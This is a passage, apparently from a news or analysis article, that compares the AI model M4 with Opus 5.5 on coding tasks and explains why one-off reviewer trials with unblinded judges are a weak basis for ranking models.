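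These trials can reveal faults that benchmarks miss, such as the crude faces, but they are a poor basis for ranking models. Each task usually ran only once, and a single comparison between two equally good models is decided by chance. The judge also usually knew which model had produced each result.

Reviewers disagree even about M4's best-known strength, front-end work, which is the part of a program that users see. 快科技 says M4 can compete with Opus 5.5 there but is weaker at the back end, which runs on the server. Opus beat M4 in 橘AI's skiing game test, which was mostly front-end work.
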